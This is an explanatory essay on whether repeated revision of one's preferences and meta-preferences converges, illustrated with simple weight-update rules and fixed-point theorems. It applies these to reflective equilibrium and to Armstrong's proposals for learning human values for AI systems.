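# Convergence and path dependence of iterated reflection on one's own preferences

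## Preferences about preferences and the problem they are meant to solve

People have preferences about their own preferences, including which to keep, which to lose, and how much each should count when two conflict. A person can revise her preferences in light of these views, look at the result, and revise again. Writers in philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence have asked where this process leads. It might settle or go on forever, and where it settles might depend on the order in which she considers things. Even if it settles, there is still the question of why anyone should treat the result as what she really values.

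Suppose a regional official values both the survival of small cultures and the freedom of individuals to live as they choose. A minority community asks her to support a law that would keep its children in schools taught in its own language until they are sixteen. Without the law the language will probably die out within two generations, but the law would deny some teenagers the schooling they would have picked for themselves. Her two values conflict, and she also has views about how much weight to give them. She thinks irreversible losses should count for more than those that can be made good, which favours the law. She also distrusts her fondness for old languages, which she suspects comes from her grandmother's stories, and this counts against the law. These further views may decide the matter for her, or they may conflict as well.

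### Preferences, meta-preferences and revision procedures

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses "preference" to mean a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another in her own judgment. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how much weight they should get. A smoker who would prefer not to prefer smoking has a meta-preference, and so does the official, who wants to keep both of her values and is unsure only how much weight to give each.

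Harry Frankfurt gave the idea of preferences about preferences its best-known form in 1971. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do a certain thing, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition also requires that the person want a particular desire to be her will, meaning the desire that actually produces her action. Frankfurt called someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. An addict who takes the drug but wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does is not a wanton, however often he takes it. The definitions can be extended beyond two levels, though Frankfurt held that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one of her desires.

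Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974) brought the idea into decision theory. Most philosophers take the objects of preference to be propositions. "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is itself a proposition, so a smoker can rank it above "I prefer smoking to abstaining", and the ordinary theory of preference applies to that ranking too. Whether this captures the unwilling addict is disputed, because some plausible-looking assumptions imply that a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she already has. If so, the motivation to revise them would have to come from something other than a preference among preferences.

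Amartya Sen arrived at a similar structure from economics. He complained that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually chooses. Sen wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). In *Rational Fools* (1977), he proposed replacing the single ordering with a richer structure that includes metarankings, which are rankings of preference orderings. The official could use a metaranking to compare the ordering she acts on with the one she would have if nostalgia played no part.

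Changing a preference requires a revision procedure, a rule that takes a person's present preferences and meta-preferences and returns revised ones. If P stands for all of these together and F for the rule, one round of revision gives F(P), a second gives F(F(P)), and so on. The rule must also settle rankings that the person's experience leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about mustard. Someone ranks brand A above B and B above C, then tires of A and comes to like C better than A. The new preference fits both the order C, A, B and the order C, B, A. The experience that prompted the change has no bearing on where B belongs, so the rule needs a further instruction, such as to move only C.

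### What behaviour leaves open

The question matters in practice for value learning, which tries to have a machine work out what a person wants so that it can act on her behalf. The obvious evidence is what she does. Economists have long constructed preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly uses a computer to search for a reward function, a numerical score for actions in situations, that would explain the observed behaviour.

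Choices are poor evidence of preferences when taken one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. If a learner records only the fruit, her choices appear inconsistent, although she is just being polite. In Erna's case, more observation and a better model of her manners would probably resolve the problem.

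In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) identified a difficulty in inferring preferences that more observation does not resolve, which they illustrate with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the cards she shares with Bob are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, and he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. Perhaps she wants the money, has worked out the odds from the cards and thinks she is ahead. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and have read his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites. If Bob does hold the tens, the same call could be a blunder by someone who wanted money or a shrewd move by someone who wanted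 Bob.

Watching Alice on other evenings would not settle what she wants, even if she knew what Bob held. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair: a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. Her policy π, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, is then p(R). Even perfect knowledge of π rules out no reward function, because for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores its input and always returns π.

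If calling scores +1, folding scores −1, and the planner picks the higher score, Alice calls. In the opposite pair, calling scores −1, folding scores +1, and the planner picks the lower score, so Alice calls again. The same double reversal works in every situation, so a person who pursues her goals sensibly and a person who has the contrary goals and reliably does the worst thing for them behave identically throughout their lives. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the general point that if rival theories agree on all possible data, no evidence will ever shift their relative probability, and either serves equally well for prediction. The choice of description does matter for a machine that has to act for the person, because one description would have it help her and the other thwart her.

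Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that a preference for simple explanations would not rule out the second description, absurd as it seems. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both parts of a description adds almost nothing to the program, so the sensible description and its reverse are about equally simple. Some useless descriptions are even simpler. One says that the person wants nothing and simply behaves as she does, and another says that she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Both are close to the shortest possible.

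These results are not equally well supported. The claim that any reward function fits any policy has a trivial proof. The claims about simplicity depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language that makes them false. They offer the last step, that a description people would find reasonable is more complex than the useless ones, as a conjecture. They argue that such a description has to record every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The mirror-image result does not depend on that conjecture and is a serious problem by itself.

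Working systems avoid the problem by assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common choice model in the field, in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]). Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how rational the person is. When β is zero, choices are random, and as it rises they get closer to optimal. Changing the sign of both β and U leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the assumption that β is not negative rules out the version with both signs reversed. This is the modeller's assumption, and no observation of the person supports it.

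Armstrong and Mindermann call such a stipulation a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a person's values that her behaviour alone cannot establish. They do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely read one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, which on this analysis shows that they share normative assumptions beyond simplicity. A value learner needs to be given such assumptions.

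### Why meta-preferences look like a way out

A designer could write the assumptions herself, but she would then be deciding, for everyone the system serves, whether a late-night purchase reflects a taste or a lapse, and whether an inherited loyalty counts for as much as one acquired after thought. Meta-preferences look attractive because they address the same kind of question and come from the person. When the official discounts her nostalgia, she tells a learner how to interpret part of her own behaviour, and no engineer has to decide what nostalgia is worth. Armstrong later sketched a way to combine a person's preferences and meta-preferences into a single utility function.

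The designer still has to make a normative assumption, though a more modest one. The official's remark about nostalgia is itself behaviour, and a learner could interpret it as a sincere report of what she thinks or as something she merely says in committee. The theorem applies to speech as much as to poker, so the designer must assume that people's considered statements about themselves are roughly sincere and competent. Most people would accept that, and it assumes far less than a list of which human motives count.

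A harder problem is that meta-preferences can be as unstable as the preferences they are supposed to govern. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values, and an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which some participants reversed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers. They argue that a learner therefore cannot simply adopt a person's own account of her rationality, because that account depends on her history and on how the question is put to her. One may hope that the instability is superficial and that further reflection would remove it.

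That hope has a long history in moral philosophy, where its goal is called reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's particular judgments and general principles fit together and create no pressure for further revision. Nelson Goodman described the process of adjustment for rules of inference. People amend a rule if it permits an inference they will not accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they will not abandon. John Rawls applied the method to justice. As Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts from considered judgments, made when she is well informed, calm and without a stake in the answer. She then looks for principles that would account for them. Where the judgments and principles conflict, she may change either, so even her firmest convictions are only "provisional fixed points". In a narrow equilibrium she does little more than tidy up her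 existing opinions. A wide one requires her to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and any relevant theory from psychology, economics or other fields.

In the official's case, the judgment is her verdict on the school law and the principle is her rule about irreversible losses. But the description is far from a revision procedure, because it requires her to remove the conflict between the two without specifying which one to change. Philosophers also disagree about whether the convictions she started with deserve any priority over those she acquires while reflecting. Armstrong and Mindermann list reflective equilibrium among the proposals that have been "underdefined and disputed". One cannot program a machine to find where the official's reflection ends until someone completes the rule, and different ways of completing it may lead to different endpoints.

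### Three separate questions

A set of preferences that a revision procedure leaves unchanged is a fixed point of that procedure. Claims about what a person would want "on reflection" raise three separate questions: whether a fixed point exists and she would reach it, whether every route would lead her to the same one, and what authority it would have once she reached it. People often run these questions together by assuming that any honest inquiry would lead her to a single, authoritative fixed point.

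Whether reflection settles depends on whether a stable set of preferences exists and whether the process reaches it. Suppose the official gives culture a weight of 0.6 and freedom 0.4, and at each round of reflection she feels she has neglected the lighter value and swaps the two weights. Equal weights would be a fixed point, since swapping them changes nothing, but she never reaches it because culture's weight alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 for as long as she continues. There is a similar doubt about whether anyone can reach wide reflective equilibrium, because it requires surveying every principle to which one's judgments might plausibly conform, and Rawls himself doubted that anyone could complete such a survey.

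Suppose she now starts with 0.45 on culture and 0.55 on freedom, and this time uses a rule that converges. She dislikes being torn, so in each round she moves half of the lighter value's weight to the heavier one. She also plans to add 0.10 to culture once, because a dead language does not come back. If she makes that addition first, culture rises to 0.55 and becomes the heavier value. It then reaches 0.775 after the next round and continues towards 1. If she applies one round of the rule first, culture drops to 0.225. The addition raises it only to 0.325, and it then falls towards 0. Both routes use the same two revisions and both converge, but she ends up supporting the law on the first and opposing it on the second. This is path dependence, meaning that the end state varies with the route even though the starting preferences are the same. Two people who start with different convictions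 and end up far apart are not an example of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in incomplete preferences. Some can be filled in exactly one way, usually because the person has a complete ranking to discover. Others she could fill in several ways, and some she cannot fill at all, such as a choice between the pyramids of Giza and the survival of the giant panda. If reflection always led her to the same preferences, that would be some evidence that she had discovered them. If it could have led to several different sets, she at least partly created her values by reflecting, which is not a fault but differs from discovering them.

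Even if every route of reflection led to the same preferences, that would not give them authority. The rule "adopt whatever weights the founder of the movement prescribes" reaches the same fixed point in one step, from any starting point and by any route. If the founder also prescribes admiration for his judgment, a person who follows the rule will approve of the procedure that gave her these preferences. Hardly anyone would say this makes the values her own. A rule that changes nothing makes every set of preferences a fixed point, including those the person most wants to be rid of.

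A preference can have authority even if other routes of reflection would have led to a different one. A woman who became a doctor after long thought could have become a violinist after equally careful thought, but she may still speak for herself when she says that she cares about medicine. Reflection may not even have to be finished for its result to have authority, since people act on their present best judgment every day and hold one another to it.

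## When repeated revision reaches a stable set of preferences

Whether the official's reflection ever settles depends on the rule she uses to revise her preferences, even when the rule is very simple. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to individual freedom, and 1 − w the weight she gives to the survival of small cultures. She supports the school law when w is below 0.5 and opposes it when w is above 0.5. A revision procedure is a function that turns her current weight w into a new weight w′. A single weight is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong, although nobody's values fit into one number and meta-preferences that refer to themselves raise further difficulties.

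### Three rules for one weight

Suppose the official thinks that the arguments she knows support a weight of 0.6 on freedom, but she dislikes sudden changes of mind. In each round she moves halfway from her present weight to 0.6, following the rule w′ = 0.5w + 0.3. If she starts at 0, her weight goes to 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625. If she starts at 1, it goes to 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.625. This averaging rule has one fixed point, 0.6. Every round halves the distance to it, so her weight gets arbitrarily close from any start, but never equals 0.6 unless she started there. She does not discover 0.6 by revising, because she wrote that figure into the rule herself.

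Now suppose she treats her own leanings as evidence. If she cares slightly more about freedom, she concludes that freedom is what really matters to her and gives it more weight, and she does the same for culture if culture is ahead. The rule w′ = 3w² − 2w³ does this. Its fixed points satisfy w = 3w² − 2w³, which rearranges to w(1 − w)(1 − 2w) = 0, so they are 0, 0.5 and 1. From starts of 0.49 and 0.51, she reaches about 0.425 and 0.575 after five rounds, about 0.075 and 0.925 after ten, and within a thousandth of 0 and 1 after twelve.

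Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to a given fixed point its basin of attraction. Under this amplifying rule, the basin of 0 contains every start below 0.5 and the basin of 1 contains every start above it, while a start of exactly 0.5 stays there. The official ends up wholly for the law or wholly against it because of an initial difference of 0.02, which she could hardly detect in herself.

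The official who swaps her two weights in every round follows the rule w′ = 1 − w. This rule has a fixed point at 0.5 and produces a cycle of length two from any other start. If she can hold only all-or-nothing views, so that w must be 0 or 1, there is no fixed point, because 0 leads to 1 and 1 leads to 0. If intermediate weights are available, she can avoid the cycle by moving only halfway towards the weight given by the swapping rule. Starting from 0.2, she then reaches 0.5 in one round and stays there. But this is a different rule, and someone has to decide that she should follow it.

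The slope of the function at a fixed point explains these differences, because each round multiplies a small gap between her weight and that point by roughly the slope. The averaging rule has a slope of 0.5, so the gap halves. The amplifying rule has a slope of 1.5 at 0.5, where small gaps grow by half, and a slope of 0 at both extremes, where they shrink very fast. The swapping rule has a slope of −1, so the gap keeps its size and changes sides. A fixed point attracts nearby starts if its slope is strictly between −1 and 1, and repels them if its slope is below −1 or above 1.

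The slope still matters once the official has settled. Knight reports an objection from David Copp that a person in reflective equilibrium may later change her mind even though the relevant facts are the same. At an attracting fixed point, further reflection undoes a small change of this kind. Under the amplifying rule, the same change from a weight of 0.5 would grow with further reflection until the official reached an extreme.

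### When reflection brings every starting point together

Mathematicians have general theorems about when a repeated process has a fixed point, whether it has only one, and whether the process reaches it. Stefan Banach's theorem covers all three questions but needs the strongest assumptions. It requires a measure of the distance between sets of preferences, and a space of possible preferences without gaps, so that any sequence whose members get ever closer together converges to a point in the space. The main condition is that revision must be a contraction, which means that for some number q below 1, one round of revision leaves any two sets of preferences at most q times as far apart as they were. Exactly one fixed point then exists, and repeated revision converges to it from every start. The averaging rule is a contraction with q = 0.5.

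Human reflection would be a contraction if any two versions of the same person, however different their starting preferences, came closer together each time they both reflected. Sometimes they plausibly would, as when two versions of the official start with different guesses about how quickly small languages die out and then read the same census. But people also interpret evidence through their existing convictions, so two versions of her could leave the same hearing further apart. The condition has to hold for every pair of starting points, so it fails if gaps grow in even one region, such as near 0.5 under the amplifying rule. There is also no agreed measure of distance between sets of values, and a rule can be a contraction on one measure but not on another.

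Some accounts of reflective equilibrium include a force that would help reflection converge. In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) describe a position in equilibrium as stable between a conservative pull from the commitments a person brings to the process and a progressive pull from goals such as simplicity and wide scope. Suppose that in every round the official averages the weight the amplifying rule recommends with the weight she held at the start. This is a stronger anchor than Beisbart and Brun require, since they ask only that revision should not change the subject. Averaging cuts the steepest slope from 1.5 to 0.75, so the rule becomes a contraction. If she starts at 0.49, she now settles near 0.48, and if she starts at 0.51, she settles near 0.52. The anchor makes her reflection converge, but the weight she settles on always depends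 on her starting weight.

A contraction also lets her bound how far her weight still has to move. If her last step had length s, the next can be at most qs, the one after that at most q²s, and so on. These add up to at most q/(1 − q) times the last step. Under the averaging rule q/(1 − q) is 1, so the distance left is never more than the last step. When she moves from 0.525 to 0.5625, a step of 0.0375, her final weight must lie between 0.525 and 0.6. That whole range is above 0.5, so she already knows that she will oppose the law. The bound is looser for rules that converge more slowly. With q = 0.9 the distance left may be nine times the last step, and with q = 0.99 ninety-nine times.

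Without a value for q, small steps are very weak evidence that revision will converge. Suppose the official changes her weight by 1/2, then by 1/3, then by 1/4, and so on, reversing direction whenever the next step would take her past 0 or 1. Starting at 0, she goes to 0.5 and 0.83, back through 0.58, 0.38, 0.22 and 0.07, and then up again. Her steps shrink towards zero, but the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so she can always cross the range again. After a thousand revisions she changes her weight by less than 0.001 at a time, and an observer would think she had made up her mind. But over the next 1,700 or so revisions, her weight moves a total distance of about 1, the full width of the range.

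In that example the rule changes from round to round, as it might for someone who grows more cautious with age. A small change in one round can also be misleading when the rule stays the same. Under the amplifying rule, an official who starts at 0.5001 moves by only 0.00005 in her first round, but about two dozen rounds later she is almost at 1.

### Fixed points that reflection may never reach

L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, meaning a set of preferences that the rule leaves unchanged, even if the rule does not shrink the gaps between different sets of preferences. The possible preferences must form a closed and bounded region in finitely many dimensions that contains the straight line between any two of its points. All possible values of a fixed number of weights, each from 0 to 1 inclusive, form such a region. The rule must also be continuous, which means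 that a small enough change in the preferences going in makes only a small change in those coming out.

The case of a single weight shows why. At w = 0 the rule cannot return less than 0, and at w = 1 it cannot return more than 1. The curve of w′ therefore starts on or above the line w′ = w and ends on or below it, so an unbroken curve must meet the line somewhere. The argument doesn't limit the number of meeting points or show that repeated revision leads to any of them. The swapping rule satisfies every condition of the theorem, but an official who starts at 0.2 never reaches 0.5.

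Continuity fits someone who adjusts her weights slightly as she considers one more case, but it doesn't fit conversion. Knight cites Michael DePaul's example of a person who becomes convinced by the worldview of a Marx or a Nietzsche, and whose new moral beliefs are discontinuous with her old ones. A threshold can also break continuity on a smaller scale. Suppose the official cuts her weight on freedom to 0.2 whenever it is above 0.5, because she decides she has become a zealot, and raises it to 0.8 whenever it is 0.5 or less, because she decides she has become a sentimentalist. The whole range of weights is open to her, but none is a fixed point, and she alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 for as long as she keeps reflecting.

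Alfred Tarski's theorem requires the possible preferences to form a complete lattice, meaning that they are ordered so that any collection of them has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. It does not require distance or continuity. The weights from 0 to 1 form a complete lattice, and so do the weights 0 and 1 alone. The rule must also be monotone, which means that if one set of preferences is at or above another, it remains so after both are revised. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees a lowest fixed point and a highest one, and the fixed point is unique only if these two are the same. The amplifying rule is monotone, with 0 as its lowest fixed point and 1 as its highest. The swapping rule reverses the order, so the theorem does not apply to it.

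For the official, monotonicity means that if one version of her starts a round caring more about freedom than another version does, she also ends the round caring at least as much as the other. Steady weighing of arguments might satisfy this. Guilt about a neglected value or a reaction against her own zeal would often violate it, because the stronger her initial leaning, the harder she pushes the other way. Both are familiar ways of reflecting, and people wouldn't generally call either one irrational.

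### Rankings that only gain comparisons

Most people could not put numbers on their values, so a theory of revision should also cover people who have only a partial ranking. Riess, Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues (2023) use Tarski's fixed-point theorem to handle partial rankings in *Network Preference Dynamics using Lattice Theory*. They note that Brouwer's theorem does not apply, because their revision rules are not continuous. A ranking can change only by whole comparisons.

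They treat a preference relation as a list of comparisons of the form "a is at least as good as b", and they place one relation above another if the first contains every comparison in the second. The lowest relation belongs to someone who has compared nothing. The highest belongs to someone who is indifferent between all the alternatives, because for every pair she holds both that a is at least as good as b and that b is at least as good as a.

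Their model describes a network of agents who influence one another, rather than one person who reflects. In each round, every agent collects its neighbours' rankings, picks out the comparisons that enough of them share, and uses these to update its own ranking. The number required varies from agent to agent and represents stubbornness. If all the updates are monotone, stable combinations of rankings exist. There may be several, including one with the fewest comparisons and one with the most.

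Riess and colleagues also point out that Tarski's theorem gives no method for finding a stable combination, so they need a further condition to show that the agents reach one. They prove that if the number of alternatives is finite and the rule only adds comparisons, the rankings stop changing after a finite number of rounds, because there are only finitely many comparisons to add. For example, five alternatives allow 20 comparisons between different alternatives, so a ranking that only gains comparisons can change at most 20 times. A similar argument covers rules that only remove comparisons.

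Riess and colleagues simulated 20 agents who ranked five alternatives and updated by adding comparisons. Every run settled, as the proof requires, but the agents did not come to agree. In the example the paper examines closely, pairs of neighbours who disagreed at the start disagreed more at the end. The measure of disagreement can never fall, because it counts the comparisons on which two agents hold opposite views and no agent ever withdraws a comparison. The result still shows that a process can converge without being a contraction, since the agents reach a stable state while moving further apart.

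The proof also holds for a single agent, so it covers a person who only ever adds comparisons. Few people reflect that way, because having second thoughts mostly means withdrawing comparisons, and someone who reflects seriously both adds and withdraws them. Riess and colleagues leave for future work the case in which some agents add comparisons while others remove them.

A rule that never withdraws a comparison also turns conflict into indifference. Suppose the official holds that passing the law is better than rejecting it, then comes to hold the opposite without withdrawing the first comparison. Her list now contains both, so she counts as indifferent in the model. Total indifference is a fixed point of every rule that only adds comparisons, because there are none left to add. Riess and colleagues suggest that an agent's "true" preferences are perhaps the stable ones. If stability were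 enough, total indifference would count among the true preferences of anyone who revised in this way.

### Bonevac's doubt about equilibrium

Daniel Bonevac's "Reflection Without Equilibrium" (2004) challenges the assumption that reflection must end in equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun draw on it to explain how one person could reach different equilibria from the same starting commitments. When several judgments and principles conflict, she has to choose which conflict to deal with first, and her powers of thought are too limited to work out in advance where every possible order would lead. This is also a reason to doubt that she will reach any equilibrium.

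Suppose the official firmly holds that the state should prevent irreversible losses and that it should not deny young people the schooling they would choose. She deals with one conflict between a principle and a verdict at a time, and she always changes the verdict. She begins by supporting the law, notices that this violates her principle about schooling, and decides to oppose it. Opposing it violates her principle about irreversible losses, so she goes back to supporting it. This is the swapping rule with principles in place of weights. Each step is a reasonable repair of the conflict in front of her, and Goodman's instruction to reject whatever breaks a rule one will not amend permits it.

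If she looked at both principles together, she would see that they conflict in this case and that she must limit one of them. She can do this with two principles and one law, but a real person has hundreds of commitments and cannot survey them all. Beisbart and Brun consider easing the burden by having her change only a few commitments at each step. They admit that this may make another difficulty worse, because several changes may look equally good at any one step, and she may need to follow up each of them. If she had two equally good options at each of 20 steps, there would be more than a million sequences to explore. Beisbart and Brun leave open whether changing a few commitments at a time makes the task manageable.

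Formal work supports a stronger reply. DebateLab@KIT's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* summarises a computational model, developed with Beisbart and Brun, in which an agent revises her commitments and her theory in turn and always reaches a fixed point. She tries to stay faithful to her original commitments, account for her current ones, and keep her theory systematic. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, likewise uses theoretical virtues such as simplicity and broad scope to guide each adjustment.

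Guidance of this kind can rule out cycles. Suppose a single score measures how well a person's whole position meets her aims, she changes her position only when the change raises the score, and she has finitely many positions to choose from. She can never return to a position she has left, because it scores lower than her present one, so she must eventually stop changing. Under this rule, the official could not alternate between supporting and opposing the law, because each position would have to score higher than the other.

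Even if revision must stop after finitely many steps, it may not stop within a lifetime, because there can be so many possible positions. A person who can accept, reject or suspend judgment on each of ten sentences has 59,049 possible positions. With a hundred sentences, the number has 48 digits. Revision may also stop too early, at a position that no single change would improve but two changes made together would.

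The assumption that the positions are finite and known in advance is also doubtful for people. In Beisbart and Brun's account, a person can take on new commitments at any stage, as she meets new evidence or considers new problems. Knight describes how arguments about a principle lead to variants of it, and how arguments about those variants lead to further ones. A person who keeps learning may reach the best position available to her and later discover a better one.

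A fixed score is harder to assume when the preferences are about other preferences. Beisbart and Brun leave open whether a person can revise the goals by which she judges her position, and someone who asks how much weight each of her values should get is often revising those goals. When the official leans towards freedom, she may judge her position by what would be lost for ever, and so decide that culture deserves more weight. Once she leans towards culture, she may judge it by what a teenager would resent, and shift back towards freedom. Each change raises her score by the standard she holds when she makes it, yet she ends up where she started. The formal reply succeeds if some standard stays fixed while everything else changes, and a defender of reflection would have to say which standard that is.

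Beisbart and Brun treat equilibrium as an ideal that people can approach, and do not claim that the process must end. They count a person as making progress when she gets closer to equilibrium. They argue that she can do so because most features of an equilibrium, though not consistency, come in degrees. Their reply is a good defence of reflecting, since a person whose commitments support one another better has gained something even if she never finishes. But it does not show that she will reach equilibrium, or even come close. Her distance from it could fall from 0.6 to 0.55 to 0.525 and so on without ever dropping below 0.5. If there are several equilibria, as under the amplifying rule, she may move towards one only by moving away from another.

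They also say that when a person's starting commitments do not allow the process to finish, she has not established a strong justification, and the method is not at fault. That is sometimes fair. But under the swapping rule, every start except 0.5 leads to an endless cycle, so the fault lies with the rule, and better starting commitments would not help.

Beisbart and Brun suggest that logicians and mathematicians have arguably reached equilibrium on elementary logic and arithmetic, though perhaps only when few background theories are involved. The example shows that Bonevac's doubt does not justify claiming that reflection never ends. It gives less reason to expect someone's views on the worth of a language or a childhood to settle in the same way, because few people who disagree about such things can point to anything like a proof.

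Another response is to accept that there may be no equilibrium and defend reflection without it. Knight describes François Schroeter's view that reflection is valuable because it turns half-formed moral notions into precise ones and exposes conflicts between them, even if it has no "stable resting point". The official could learn a great deal this way about why the school law troubles her. But anyone who defends reflection on these grounds can no longer assume that there is something the official would want at the end of it.

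## Hierarchies, loops and infinite levels of meta-preferences

The official's values kept cycling because the standard she used to judge them changed whenever they did. One remedy is to arrange her views in levels, with her preferences about laws and languages at the bottom and her views about how much those preferences should count above them. Each view may adjust only what is below it, so changes at the bottom cannot alter the standard at the top.

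Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda is the most detailed proposal of this kind. He wants to construct a utility function (a numerical score for every possible state of the world) for one person at one moment, which an AI system could then pursue. He chose this form partly because he wants revision to end. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he argues that people who gain more control over their own minds will move towards utility functions anyway, because any other form of preference loses value needlessly. He would rather build something stable now than let people's preferences drift in a direction nobody controls.

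### Collecting the pieces

Armstrong starts from partial preferences, which compare situations that differ in one respect, within a person's own mental model of a small part of the world. Someone planning an evening at the cinema may prefer going with a friend to going alone. Her model contains the film, herself and the friend, and almost anything else could change without affecting it. Each partial preference has a weight that represents how strongly the person holds it.

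Armstrong avoids the result he proved with Mindermann by looking for preferences in mental models and not in behaviour alone. He acknowledges that this is itself a normative assumption. It is demanding because a learner would have to identify the models inside a person's head and work out what their parts refer to, and Armstrong regards this task as the more important half of the project.

At any moment a person has only a few such models in mind, so the learner has to ask her questions. But a question can create the preference it was meant to uncover. In an earlier post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction. This person will oppose it if the description begins with lazy people who cheat, and favour it if the description begins with efficient people who optimise.

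The 2019 agenda therefore uses one-step hypotheticals. These questions take a person a short way from her present situation, without a long description that could sway her. For example, one might ask her to imagine that she and her family are in space. Her answers about extreme cases, such as heaven or conscious plants, count for less because her ordinary concepts may no longer apply there. The restriction limits how far a questioner can lead her, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the two descriptions of liposuction differ in their first few words.

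The restriction also rules out much of what philosophers mean by reflection. *Conditional meta-preferences* points out that many meta-preferences are conditional, such as wanting to adopt a philosophical position if someone offers a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if it leads to disasters. Armstrong accepts a conditional meta-preference only if a short stretch of information could meet its condition. Without this limit, a person's wish to believe whatever long theory convinces her would let back in all the persuasion that the one-step rule was designed to exclude.

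The learner then groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to rank all possible worlds in the one respect it concerns. It combines the groups in a weighted sum. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises, because people's preferences are rarely exact opposites. For example, someone who likes bacon and wants to stay slim can usually satisfy both preferences to some degree.

Adding is only one possible default. Suppose someone wants to be a good scientist and a loyal friend. One job would score 9 for science and 1 for friendship, and another would score 4 for each. A sum favours the first job by 10 to 8. Counting only the lower score favours the second by 4 to 1. Armstrong adds preferences about the world, but he suggests a smoothed minimum for preferences about what kind of person to be, because he thinks these are more fragile. *Relative exchange rate between preferences*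 records how his views changed, from a sum to a smoothed minimum and then to a formula that follows the trade-offs people make. These defaults could give the same person different utility functions from the same answers.

### One pass from top to bottom

Suppose a man is deciding how to spend a bonus. His preference for comfort has weight 4 and his preference for generosity has weight 3, so he would keep the money. He also has a second-level preference to be more generous, which multiplies the weight of generosity by 1.5 and brings it to 4.5, so he would now give the money away. But he distrusts resolutions he makes just after a charity appeal, and this third-level preference halves the adjustment. Generosity gains 0.75 instead of 1.5 and ends at 3.75, so he would again keep the money.

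The calculation starts with his distrust of resolutions. No preference lies above it, so it applies at full strength and determines how much his wish to be generous counts. That wish then determines the weight of generosity. A man with 50 meta-preferences, each referring only to those below it, would need 50 such adjustments and then a final sum. One pass down a finite hierarchy always ends, because each meta-preference is applied once and nothing below it can change its weight. Being higher does not make a preference stronger, however. In Armstrong's scheme, a vague wish to meet some formal standard need not override a deep love for a particular person.

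The procedure returns an answer because the designer runs it once, but that answer is not a fixed point. After the third-level correction, his wish to be generous multiplies the weight of generosity by 1.25. If he adopts 3.75 as his new weight and keeps the same meta-preferences, a second pass raises it to about 4.69, and he gives the money away after all. The wish "I want to be more generous" does not specify how often it should apply. It could reasonably be read as a wish to be more generous than he originally was, in which case it should not count twice.

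The designer also chooses the order of the meta-preferences. Suppose the man's wish to be generous includes a wish to disregard his excuses for meanness, and he would count his distrust of charity appeals as one of them. Each meta-preference then affects the other. Generosity gets 3.75 if the distrust is on top and 4.5 if the wish is. Armstrong requires an ordering before the pass can begin, but in a case like this the man's preferences do not provide one.

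How a meta-preference changes a weight is another choice. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applies his procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins, and meta-preferences add or subtract weight instead of multiplying it. One of the robot's meta-preferences is that only preferences involving the bins should count. It has enough weight to cancel the preferences about objects on the conveyor belt. Another is that preferences about eggs should mirror those about cubes. It has too little weight to achieve this fully, so the preferences end up almost symmetrical.

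The robot example also shows how a default can add new preferences. The robot prefers that eggs not move along the belt, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg elsewhere. The procedure fills this gap by giving the two categories the same average value. An egg near the start of the belt therefore scores higher than one on the floor, which Armstrong admits is not what common sense would suggest.

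Some meta-preferences concern the synthesis itself. The robot might prefer to reduce the weight of any preference that varies with the phrasing of the question. Armstrong weighs such a preference against the default method, which has its own weight, rather than letting it replace the default. If the default had weight 3, the preference had weight 1, and influence were proportional to weight, the preference would determine a quarter of the result. A passing thought about method therefore cannot take over all of someone's values, and a slightly stronger one makes only a slightly larger difference. But these limits depend on the default's weight, which does not come from the person.

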